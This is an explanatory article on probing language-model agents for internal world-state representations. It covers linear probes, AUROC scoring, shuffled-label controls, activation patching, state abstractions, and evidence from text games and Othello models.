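# Probing language-model agents for internal representations of world state

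## What is measured when an agent is probed

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly reads an observation from an environment, chooses an action and receives the result. The environment may be a text game, a grid, a web shop or a code repository. To act well, the agent has to keep track of the environment's state. When it fails, its behaviour alone does not show whether it lost track of that state or tracked it correctly and still acted badly.

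To probe a model, researchers record the numbers it computes while it runs, train a small classifier to predict some fact about the environment from those numbers, and compare the classifier's predictions with the truth. The method predates agents. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), it first became popular between 2016 and 2019, when researchers mostly wanted to know what language models had learned about grammar. Unlike grammatical facts, the facts an agent needs change as it acts.

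### One agent, five steps

A hypothetical agent has to leave a study. The door is locked, and the key is in a closed drawer. After each result, the agent writes a short note describing the current situation.

| Step | Action | Observation | World state afterwards | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open door | "It won't open." | door locked, drawer closed, key in drawer | door locked, holding nothing |
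| 2 | open drawer | "There is a brass key inside." | door locked, drawer open, key in drawer | door locked, key in drawer |
| 3 | take key | "Taken." | door locked, drawer open, agent has key | door locked, holding key |
| 4 | unlock door | "Click." | door unlocked but shut, drawer open, agent has key | door locked, holding key |
| 5 | look at door | "A heavy oak door, shut." | same as after step 4 | door locked, holding key |

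The *world state* is the set of facts about the environment at a given step, as a simulator would report them. The agent never sees this report. The *transcript* is all the text the model can read. After step 2, it contains the task, the opening description, two actions, two observations and two log entries. Each further step adds an action, an observation and a log entry. The *state log* is the part of the transcript where the agent or its software records what was done or what is now true.

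The agent did not update its log at step 4, so the log is wrong after step 5. The latest observation at that point doesn't show whether the door is locked. A reader can work this out from the rest of the transcript, but only by combining the click at step 4 with the fact that nobody has locked the door since.

An environment is *partially observable* when the agent cannot observe its state directly. In the usual notation, the environment is in state s_t when the agent takes action a_t. The environment then moves to state s_{t+1} with a probability that depends on s_t and a_t, and emits an observation o_{t+1} that depends on s_{t+1} and often on a_t. The agent chooses a_t using only the history o_0, a_0, o_1, …, o_t.

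*TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) presents a toolkit that generates text games and keeps the full state of each one, which makes it a ready source of labels for probes. The paper gives the example of an agent that finds a locked blue chest and needs to know whether it saw or picked up a blue key earlier, which it can't learn from the room it is in. Similarly, the game may reply "taken" whether the agent tried to take the key or an apple, so the reply alone doesn't identify the object. Outside games, the hidden part of the state is far larger. For an agent working in a company's systems, *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) counts the whole digital workspace as state, including perhaps millions of files, along with service settings and logs. One action exposes only an updated record or an error message.

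Older agents needed extra memory components for this. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) simulates a household in which objects may be inside closed drawers and cabinets. Its agent received only the opening description, the goal and the latest observation, so it was built with a recurrent memory and a queue of recent observations. A language-model agent usually has its transcript instead, and nothing is lost as long as the text fits. But the transcript mostly records changes. The words "the door is unlocked" appear nowhere in the five steps, for example, so the model has to work out the door's present state from the changes.

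### Agents that write their own state log

One remedy is to make the agent write down the current state. *StateAct* (Rozanov and Rei, 2024) prompted language models to write the goal, the current state, their reasoning and an action at every step, all of which stayed in the transcript for later steps. In ALFWorld, the state was the agent's location and what it was carrying. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, this agent completed 77% of 134 ALFWorld tasks, compared with 64% for ReAct, a standard design in which the agent writes only reasoning and actions.

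To check the log's accuracy, Rozanov and Rei compared it with a rule-based tracker they wrote, which followed the agent's accepted commands (after a successful "go to fridge 1", the location becomes fridge 1). The two agreed 88% of the time. That is good, but the fields were simple, and an error in roughly one case in eight is a lot for a record that the agent later rereads.

It is also unclear how much the log contributed. Adding the state to an agent that already wrote its goal and reasoning raised average ALFWorld success across five open models from 0.65 to 0.66. In a simulated web shop, the same addition raised the score from 0.18 to 0.28. Rozanov and Rei suspect that the repeated goal produced most of the improvement in ALFWorld. Later designs still use an explicit estimate. The agent in *PABU* (2026) maintains a belief about the current situation, built from past actions and partial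 observations, and uses it to choose its actions.

A state log is useful for probing because it provides a written account to compare with the model's internal representation. But once the agent has written "holding key", a probe that detects the key may be picking up only those two words.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. *Activations* are the vectors it computes at each layer and token position. Most of the studies below read the *residual stream*, the running vector to which each layer adds. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write it as

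h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the stream once the attention output has gone in. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small network, transforms what is already at a position. Since every layer adds to the stream, a fact that one layer works out can remain there for later layers to pick up.

The model produces one vector, typically of a few thousand numbers, for every layer and every token, and a researcher has to choose which to probe. For an agent, the natural choice is the last token before it writes its action, because attention can by then have gathered information from the whole transcript. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) probed their grid-navigation agents at this token in *Represented but Not Used*.

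### The linear probe

A *linear probe* turns one such vector into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation vector, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h is computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose h had only three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), and training had produced w = (1, 0.5, −1) and b = 0.2. Then w·h + b = 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.2, and p is about 0.77. If the probe is for the fact "the door is unlocked", it assigns that fact a probability of about 77%. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model, so that p is high when the fact holds and low when it doesn't.

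A world state contains many facts, and researchers commonly use one probe for each. For planning problems, *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) uses a separate classifier for every statement that can be true or false of a state. The classifiers' predictions together make up the *decoded state*, which may differ from the true state.

The probe must then be tested on cases it has not seen. The planning study splits its pooled activations at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. A random split can put neighbouring steps of one run in both sets, and because those steps share nearly all of their text, a probe can do well by recognising the run. Keeping all the steps of a task in the same set is safer. Luo and colleagues trained on 1,200 grid maps, used another 100 for validation and tested on a final 100.

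### Scoring the probe

Accuracy is a poor measure when one answer is much more common than the others. If the door is locked at 90% of steps, a probe that always answers "locked" is right 90% of the time but has learned nothing. Many studies therefore report *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) interprets this area as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

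Suppose the probe assigns scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three steps where the door is unlocked, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two steps where it is locked. Pairing each unlocked step with each locked step gives six pairs. The unlocked step scores higher in all of them except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs ranked correctly, which is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The probe that always outputs "locked" also gets 0.5, because every pair is a tie and a tie counts as half.

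### The shuffled-label control

A high score may still reflect the probe's own capacity to learn, rather than anything the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by training probes to predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the assignments. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores *selectivity*, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The larger probe's extra 0.1 points on the real task therefore shows little about ELMo, since that probe could also learn most of the random assignments.

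With agents, researchers more often shuffle the real labels and retrain the probe. An unlocked door tends to stay unlocked, so the same label often repeats for many steps. Shuffling single steps would destroy that pattern and make the control too easy to beat. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which probes small models trained on formal puzzles, moves the labels of whole trajectories from one sequence to another. Its control probes did only as well as position in the sequence alone would allow, which was about 50% on a parity task where the real probes reached almost 100%.

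A probe can appear to detect whether the door is unlocked when it has only learned the step number, because in the study the door is never unlocked before step 4. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position by shuffling labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position. Its probes still outperform these controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another.

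*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but argues that Hewitt and Liang's random control task hardly resembles language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, while the control gives each word one fixed label and is best solved by pure memorisation. A probe that beats the control has not simply memorised, but it may still be reading something that correlates with the state, such as the word "Click".

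### Activation patching

All of this evidence is correlational. To find out whether an activation affects what the model does, researchers change it. *Activation patching* copies activations from one run into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs. Applied to the study, these would use two transcripts without the log, identical except that at step 4 one has "Click." and the other "Stuck."

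1. Run the model on the "Click." transcript and save its activations. This is the donor run.
2. Run it on the "Stuck." transcript and record its output. This is the original run.
3. Run it on the "Stuck." transcript again, but overwrite the activations at a chosen layer and position with those from the donor.

The output needs a single number. A convenient one is the model's raw score for "open the door" minus its raw score for "search the desk". The recovered fraction is then

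R = (patched − original) / (donor − original)

If the original run gives −2, the donor +4 and the patched run +1, R is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, which means the patch has moved the agent halfway from its original preference to the donor's. An R of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it had the full effect. Barez and colleagues warn that R can fall below 0 or rise far above 1, and that it becomes erratic when the donor and original values are close.

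The choice of prompt pair determines what an activation patching experiment measures. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that a positive result concerns only the difference between the two prompts and does not extend to other kinds of prompts. Both prompts should also resemble text the model normally processes. An alternative to using a second natural prompt is to corrupt the input with random noise. When Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced peaks in the patching effect two to five times as high as those from swapping in a similar word. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings.

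The direction of copying also matters. Copying "Click." activations into the "Stuck." run tests whether they are *sufficient* to produce the "Click." run's choice. Copying "Stuck." activations into the "Click." run tests whether the activations they replace were *necessary* for that choice. The two results can differ. If the model holds the fact in two places, overwriting one may change nothing, so a null result is weak evidence that the model ignores the fact. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the loss when researchers disabled the main one.

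A large R can mislead as well. Near the end of the network, the vector at the last token may already contain the decision, so copying the whole of it moves the choice along with the state. A narrower patch replaces only the part of the vector that lies along the probe's direction:

h_new = h_original + [(h_donor − h_original)·u] u, with u = w/‖w‖

The edit changes the activation only along the probe's direction, u. If the agent's action changes as a result, the model uses at least some of the information the probe reads.

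### Three separate claims

**The state can be decoded from the activations.** A probe supports this claim if it scores well on unseen tasks and beats its controls. The claim is only that the information is present. Barez and colleagues point out that a vector may hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

The claim that activations reveal the world state better than the transcript does should be tested against a *text baseline*, which predicts the same fact from the transcript alone. The model computes its activations from the transcript with fixed weights, so the transcript is their only source of information about the current episode. Any advantage must lie in how easily a simple probe can extract the fact and in what the model learned in training, such as what a click means when someone turns a key. Beating a strong language model that reads the same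 transcript and answers the question directly is much stronger evidence for the claim than beating a word counter.

Accurate decoding of a state does not show that the agent's action depends on it. Luo and colleagues tested agents that crossed a 5×5 grid while seeing only the four adjacent cells. One linear probe could recover the part of the map seen so far with very high accuracy, and another could rank the possible moves by their distance from the goal. Across three models, the second probe picked the best move while the agent preferred a worse one in 34.2% to 58.3% of the states tested. The reverse happened in at most 1.8%. Some of this imbalance comes from the design, because they trained the probe on correct rankings but did not train the agents on them, so the probe may be finishing a calculation that the model never completes. But when they shifted the activations along the probe's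 direction, the agents' choices changed only slightly and inconsistently.

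## Defining the state and labelling it: evidence from text games

Training a probe requires labels, so a researcher must first decide which facts make up the world state and determine whether each one holds at every step. Text games make this easy because the program that runs the game already tracks these facts.

### Labels from a simulator

TextWorld stores a game's state as a collection of logical facts. Côté and colleagues give the example of a kitchen with a table, a fridge and an apple:

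at(fridge, kitchen), at(table, kitchen), in(apple, fridge), open(fridge), at(player, kitchen)

Each action is a rule that removes some facts and adds others. To take food from a container, the player must be in the same room, the container must be open and the food must be inside it. Taking the apple deletes in(apple, fridge), adds in(apple, inventory) and leaves the other facts unchanged. The transitions are deterministic, so a researcher can replay a list of commands and get the exact facts after each one. A statement is labelled "true" if it is among those facts and "false" otherwise.

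The same program also works out which commands are possible at each step and keeps track of a sequence of commands that would win the game from the current position. A replay can therefore provide labels such as "the apple is in the fridge", "the player can take the apple" and "the next command on a winning route is to take the apple".

The simulator's state includes facts the player hasn't observed. If the game starts in the bedroom, the simulator lists the fridge as being in the kitchen, but the player has seen neither. If a probe can't recover the fridge's location at that point, this doesn't show that the model has failed.

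### Reading beakers and rooms from BART and T5

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, dealt with this by giving each statement one of three labels. A statement is true if it holds in every situation compatible with the text so far, false if it holds in none of them, and unknown otherwise. In the locked study described earlier, "the key is in the drawer" is unknown until the agent opens the drawer at step 2.

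Someone who has played many similar games can correctly guess some facts about things they haven't seen or touched, and a language model trained on many transcripts might do the same. A rule that the player knows only what it has seen or touched would miss these facts. So Li, Nye and Andreas trained a separate labelling model to read a transcript and write out all the true and false facts. They used the label "unknown" where its confidence fell below a threshold.

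The labeller was itself a copy of BART, one of the two models being studied, so the label "unknown" meant only that a BART model could not determine whether a fact was true. A probe on BART could therefore agree with the labels partly because the two models had the same limitations. This problem does not affect one reported figure, that 95.1% of the facts BART's probe marked as true were true in the simulator.

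BART and T5 are small by current standards, with 139 and 220 million parameters in the versions used. Both have an encoder, which turns each input token into a vector, and a decoder, which generates a continuation from those vectors. Li, Nye and Andreas trained each model to continue two kinds of text, then froze its weights and probed the encoder's vectors.

The first dataset, Alchemy, consists of instructions that people wrote for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids. Each text begins with the contents of seven beakers, so the later states are fully known. The model learned to predict the next instruction. For TextWorld, three automatic players, one perfect and two partly random, produced 4,000 training transcripts from 79 game worlds and 500 test transcripts from nine others. Here the model learned to predict both the next command and the game's reply.

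A single probe handled every statement in a dataset. For TextWorld it worked as follows:

1. Write the statement as a sentence, such as "the chest is open", run it through the same encoder and average the resulting vectors. Call the average e.
2. Average the transcript's vectors at all mentions of the chest. Call this m.
3. Compute eᵀWm + b once for each of the three labels, with a separate learned matrix W and number b for each, and choose the label with the highest score.

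The Alchemy probe was similar, but it took m only from the words that gave the beaker's *initial* contents and had to predict the *final* contents. That can work because BART's and T5's encoders process text in both directions, so the vectors for early words can reflect later instructions. The models behind most current agents process text from left to right, so the vector for an early word can't reflect anything that happened afterwards, and a probe has to use the vector for a later token.

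The table gives the percentage of beakers or game entities for which the probe got every fact right, and the percentage of texts for which it got the entire state right.

| Source of the prediction | Alchemy, per beaker | Alchemy, entire state | TextWorld, per entity | TextWorld, entire state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
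| Probe on a model without pretraining | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Probe on a model with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Guess that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The entire-state scores are much lower than the per-entity scores partly because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If a probe is right about each of seven beakers 75% of the time, independently, it gets all seven right only 13% of the time (0.75⁷). However, the per-entity scores overstate how well the probe does. In TextWorld, always guessing the most common state gives the right answer for 82% of entities without using a model.

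Alchemy has a similar problem, because most beakers don't change. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), which tests models on a related task with boxes, separates out the boxes that no operation has affected, since a model can get these right by copying the initial description. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that later work traced most of the 2021 probing accuracy to trivial cases like these. The original error analysis supports this. BART's probe was wrong on 13.3% of unchanged beakers and 44.6% of changed ones. Since about 63% of beakers were unchanged, they account for roughly 54 of the probe's 75 percentage points of accuracy.

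Still, the probe correctly labelled 55% of the beakers that had changed, where copying always fails. Some of those labels may be guesses too, because 63% of the probe's wrong predictions were "empty", and it may have learned that a beaker someone has acted on is probably empty. Its error rate also rose from 11.3% after one instruction to 33.4% after four.

Li, Nye and Andreas trained a full BART decoder to write out the final Alchemy state from the same vectors. It got the entire state right 53.5% of the time, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. Either the encoder stores much of the state in a form that a linear probe can't extract, or the decoder computed the state itself.

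### Emptying a beaker by editing the vectors

Li, Nye and Andreas edited these representations to test whether they affect what the model writes. They used a version of Alchemy with template-generated instructions, which made the output easy to check. Two texts started with the same beakers, but one ended by draining the first beaker and the other by draining the second. They encoded both texts and, in the first text's encoding, replaced the vectors for the description of the second beaker with those from the second text.

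No real text produced this mixture, but if the vectors encode the beakers' contents, the decoder should treat both beakers as empty and avoid instructions that drain, pour or mix either one. With T5, 75.4% of the instructions generated from the mixture were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% from the two unedited encodings. With BART, the figures were 57.7%, 20.4% and 16.1%.

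This is good evidence that the encoder's vectors carry information about the final contents and that the decoder uses it. The evidence is less specific than an edit along the probe's direction would provide, because the swap replaced whole vectors. Also, a quarter of T5's instructions still used a beaker that should have been empty.

*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (Toshniwal, 2022) reports a less encouraging result from a harder test. After training BART on Alchemy in the same way, Toshniwal gave it 100 texts, each with a list of possible and impossible next instructions. The instruction BART rated most likely was possible in 48% of cases, compared with about 46% for choosing at random. Training the model to write out the state as well raised this to between 70% and 74%. The two studies don't really conflict, because choosing an instruction that is possible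 given all seven beakers is much harder than leaving a freshly drained beaker alone. With unedited vectors, BART left the drained beaker alone in 96% of cases for the first kind of text and 88% for the second.

BART and T5 also processed only transcripts of games that others had played. They learned to predict commands, but no game executed their predictions. The 2021 study by Li, Nye and Andreas therefore shows that a model trained on text can form a partial record of a changing situation, and that editing this record changes the model's output. It doesn't show whether a model keeps such a record when its own mistakes determine its later input, or whether errors in its output come from errors in the record.

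### State abstraction

A model can have a low entire-state score and still track what its task requires, because many tasks need only part of the state. For example, counting the objects in each box requires only one number per box. Those counts are not enough to predict what will happen when the key moves to another box.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which studies how agents learn from rewards, have a theory of what a simplified state can leave out. An *abstraction* is a function φ that maps each state s to a simpler state φ(s), so that states differing only in unimportant details become the same. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, list five kinds, which differ in what they preserve. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, use three of them to study language models. For any two states s₁ and s₂ that φ merges:

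- A dynamics-preserving abstraction requires that every action a brings the same reward, R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a), and leads to each simplified state with the same probability. It still allows predictions of what will happen next.
- A value-preserving abstraction requires Q\*(s₁, a) = Q\*(s₂, a) for every action a, where Q\* is the total reward to expect from taking a and then acting as well as possible. The agent can still tell how good or bad each action is, but it may no longer be able to predict the next state.
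- An action-preserving abstraction requires only that the best action is the same, π\*(s₁) = π\*(s₂).

The paper calls these abstractions world-irrelevant, Q\*-irrelevant and π\*-irrelevant because they drop details that are irrelevant to the world's dynamics, the values and the best action, respectively.

Walsh and colleagues describe a small grid in which one available action changes a colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour. The colour affects that action's value, so a value-preserving abstraction has to keep it, along with both of the agent's coordinates. But changing the colour is never the best action, and an action-preserving abstraction can drop everything except one coordinate. An agent that plans or learns using only the action-preserving abstraction can end up with a worse strategy, even though that abstraction is enough for acting well once the best actions are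 known.

### A probe that fails on a competent agent

Three boxes, A, B and C, stand in a row from left to right. A key, a coin and a shell are each in one of the boxes, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 arrangements, all equally likely. The agent has read where everything is. It stands at A and can move left, move right or take the key. It has to get the key in as few steps as possible, so its best action is to take the key if the key is in A and to move right otherwise.

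Suppose that the vector at the agent's last token encodes only the choice between "take" and "move right". If it indicates "take", the key must be in A, but nine arrangements of the coin and the shell remain possible. If it indicates "move right", 18 arrangements remain. The best possible probe for the full state is therefore right in only 2 of the 27 cases, or 7%, even though the agent makes the best move in all of them. The probe's accuracy on the coin's location is one third, which is chance.

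This vector is action-preserving but nothing more. It merges "key in B" with "key in C", since both call for a move to the right. The key is two steps away in one case and three in the other, so the values differ. After one move, the agent should take the key in one case and keep walking in the other, so the vector can't predict what comes next either. (Strictly, all three abstractions may drop the coin and the shell, which affect neither the reward nor the agent's options.)

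None of this hurts the agent, because it can reread the transcript at the next step. It would matter if the description dropped out of the transcript and someone then asked the agent for the coin.

### Which version of the state models encode

Li, Cao and Cheung designed a task called RePlace to separate the three abstractions. In Othello, by contrast, the legal moves reveal most of the board, so a successful board probe can't show whether the network has learned a general model of the world or only what the task requires.

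In RePlace, the model reads the current and desired contents of a set of containers and must write the actions that turn the first into the second. In one example, Basket A holds a creature and a letter but should hold only the creature, and the agent is standing next to the basket, so the next action is to grab the letter. One version of the task puts the containers in a row, and the other, built with TextWorld, puts the objects in a grid of six rooms. Unlike a full agent, the model gets no observations while it works, so it has to infer the effects of its own actions.

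The researchers tested several models, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3. Llama 2 13B solved 3% of the tasks in the row version when given two worked examples in the prompt, and 88% after fine-tuning on correct solutions. The researchers then trained small two-layer probes on the vector from which the model predicts its next action. To make scores for different facts comparable, they rescaled each score so that 0 means no better than random guessing and 100 means perfect.

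| Fact | Abstractions that need it | Llama 2 13B, prompted | Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the containers | none | 21 | 18 |
| Current contents of each container | dynamics | 4 | 8 |
| What the agent holds | dynamics, value | 32 | 29 |
| Where the agent is | dynamics, value | 17 | 98 |
| Objects within reach | value | 44 | 91 |
| Containers to visit, in order | value | 0 | 59 |
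| Next object to handle | value, action | 12 | 80 |
| Direction of that object | action | 18 | 92 |

Fine-tuning made the agent's position and the facts about the next moves much easier to decode, but made little difference to how easily the contents of the containers could be decoded. The other fine-tuned models and the grid version showed the same pattern. Li, Cao and Cheung conclude that models that do the task well keep a goal-oriented version of the state and discard most of the rest.

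A further experiment supports this, using a variant of the task in which the agent sometimes had to paint objects, so that colour mattered. A probe for whether a nearby object lacked a given colour scored 0 in a model fine-tuned on the original task and 38 in one fine-tuned on the painting task. But adding pointless moves to the training solutions didn't make the models encode more of the general state.

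One exception to this pattern is what the agent is holding. An agent needs to know this to judge which actions are legal, but probes for it scored about 30 in every model, whether or not the model could do the task. The highest scores were for the next object and its direction. Together these determine the next action, so a probe that finds them just before the model acts may be detecting the decision rather than knowledge about the world. The results for the objects within reach and the containers to visit later are better evidence of a state representation.

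### Where the rest of the state is

"Discard" is also too strong, because it applies to only one token. The probe for a container's contents receives a second vector that identifies the object in question. In the main experiment this was the object's ordinary word vector, which carries no information about the current task. When the researchers replaced it with vectors that the fine-tuned Llama 2 13B had computed at the object's mentions in the prompt, the score for current contents rose from 8 to 93, and a probe given only those vectors scored 96.

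So the locations were available in the model's activations, but not at the last token. Finding them at the mentions isn't difficult, since the prompt names each object right after its container and most objects stay where they are. The model can still use attention to retrieve a location when it needs one. The difference in token position also explains part of the apparent conflict with the 2021 study, whose probes read the vectors at mentions of the beakers and game objects.

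Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found much the same in CodeLlama 13B, an older model trained on code. Their texts describe seven boxes and a series of changes, then end with an incomplete sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained two sets of probes at that last word, one to identify which box each object was in and the other to identify whether each object was in the box in question. For objects the text had mentioned, the first set stayed below 30% accuracy (chance was about 12%), while the second reached nearly 90% (chance was about 50%). Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the information it needs once the question is clear, rather than updating a complete picture as it reads.

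An agent is rarely asked such an explicit question, but its goal and next action probably play the same role. If so, a probe at the last token before an action is likely to detect what that action requires and miss much of what the agent could look up. For instance, the agent may still have access to the walls of a grid even if the probe detects them only weakly at that token. A fair test for lost information should also probe the tokens where the fact entered the transcript and, ideally, ask the model about it directly.

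It also helps to know which facts a task needs. In RePlace, Li, Cao and Cheung could derive them mathematically, but for most agent environments nobody can. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) suggests a way to find them by experiment. Its agents use learned programs that turn observations into a few lasting variables and discard the text. For ALFWorld tasks that involve finding an object and putting it somewhere, the variables cover the agent's location, the places it has searched, the target location, what it is carrying and the current phase of the task. Across the evaluation, seven of eight groups of variables proved important, in that hiding them lowered the success rate by up to 36.1 percentage points. The variables are stored in software outside the model, so they aren't evidence about its activations, but they are sensible facts to probe for because agents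 do measurably worse without them.

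## Choosing a probe and checking it by editing: evidence from board games

After deciding which facts to look for, a researcher has to choose a probe. A weak probe can miss a fact that the activations contain, and a strong one can compute a fact that the model hasn't computed. Board games show both problems clearly, because the list of moves determines the position of every piece and a short program can label every square.

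### Othello from moves alone

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc has to trap at least one opposing disc in a line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so the last few moves don't show who holds which square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the moves so far. Each move was a single token naming a square. The model received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, the other on about 140,000 championship games.

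The version trained on random games made an illegal top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain the 0.01% rate. The researchers removed a quarter of all possible games from the training data by excluding one of the four possible opening moves, and the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly. Even at the best layer, they misclassified 20.4% of squares for the random-games version, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7% for the random-games version and 9.4% for the championship version, compared with 25.4% for the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but nonlinearly.

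### Editing one disc

To test whether the model uses this representation, they altered one square at a time:

1. Choose a square and a new content for it, such as turning a white disc black, and work out which moves would be legal on the altered board.
2. Run the model on the original moves as far as a middle layer, then adjust the activation vector at the last token until the probe reads the altered board.
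3. Repeat the adjustment at every later layer. Each layer brings in information from earlier tokens, which still reflects the original board. In one example, a single edit had worn off by the next layer.
4. Compare the model's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

The adjustment repeats a small step:

x_new = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here x is the activation vector, L measures how far the probe's output is from the altered board, and α sets the size of the step. Training a probe uses the same kind of step, but it changes the probe's weights instead of x.

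If the altered board has N legal moves, the score counts the illegal moves among the model's top N predictions plus the legal moves missing from them. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so each mistake counts twice. Over 1,000 altered boards that could occur in a real game, the edited model averaged 0.12 errors, or one wrong move in about 17 boards. Without the edit, the model averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the same boards. Over another 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, it averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. The second result is more impressive because the model can't have learned the right replies to those positions from its training games.

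### Mine and yours instead of black and white

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reused the random-games version and changed only the labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe got wrong at its best layer.

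| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4 | 25.0 |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4 |

With relative labels, the simplest probe became the most accurate. The second study also used a stricter test, scoring the probes on 1,000 separate games, whereas the first had split individual positions at random.

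A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours". Let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when m × t = +1. Suppose the activations contain m and t but not their product. A linear probe for "black" computes

w₁m + w₂t + b

The scores for the two cases where the disc is black (m = t = 1 and m = t = −1) add up to 2b, and so do the scores for the two cases where it is white. The linear probe has to give both black cases a positive score and both white cases a negative one, which is impossible because 2b would have to be both positive and negative. The nonlinear probe succeeds because a hidden layer can compute the product of m and t.

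The error rates fit this account. On average, discs occupy about 47% of the squares. A probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong on roughly 24% of squares, which is close to the error rate of the linear colour probes.

Relative labels also made editing simpler. Instead of many small steps, Nanda and colleagues added one vector at every layer:

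x_new = x + α p

where p is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at the chosen square. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit, and erasing a disc left 0.02. They also found attention heads that looked only at the current player's own moves, and others that looked only at the opponent's.

The result also held in other networks. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained models on variants of the game, including one in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Linear probes with the relative labels recovered the board state in each variant. In models that had learned two games, editing the model's representation of one game's board worked almost as well with the other game's probe as with its own.

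A failed probe may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong labels. An agent's activations might encode "the key is in the next room" rather than "the key is in the kitchen", so a linear probe for the second fact could fail even though the agent is tracking the key. But if the researcher tries enough sets of labels, one will probably score well by luck. Testing the probe on new episodes guards against this. So does editing the activations along the probe's direction, because a direction that fits the data by chance is unlikely to change the model's moves in the right way.

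### How strong a probe to use

Because the moves determine the board, a strong enough probe could work out the board from activations that merely preserve the list of moves. The nonlinear probe's success with the colour labels is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer stronger probes. Hewitt and Liang point out more generally that if the activations lose nothing of the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. A linear probe can compute much less, so when it succeeds, the model has probably done most of the computation needed to get the board from the moves.

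In the first Othello study, the probe's hidden layer lowered the error rate on an untrained network by only about one percentage point, which suggests that the probe couldn't reconstruct the board by itself. This check is only partial, because an untrained network may store the moves in a form that is harder to use.

Control tasks measure a probe's own capacity more directly, and they can guide its design. When Hewitt and Liang shrank the hidden layer of their part-of-speech probe from 1,000 units to 10, the gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task grew from 4.5 points to 16.6, while accuracy on the real task fell by 0.1 points. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining a probe, did not reliably widen the gap. The controls also changed which layer looked better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer of ELMo than on the second (97.2%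 against 96.6%), but the gap was larger on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Probes may do better on the first layer only because it makes it easier to recognise each word and memorise its label.

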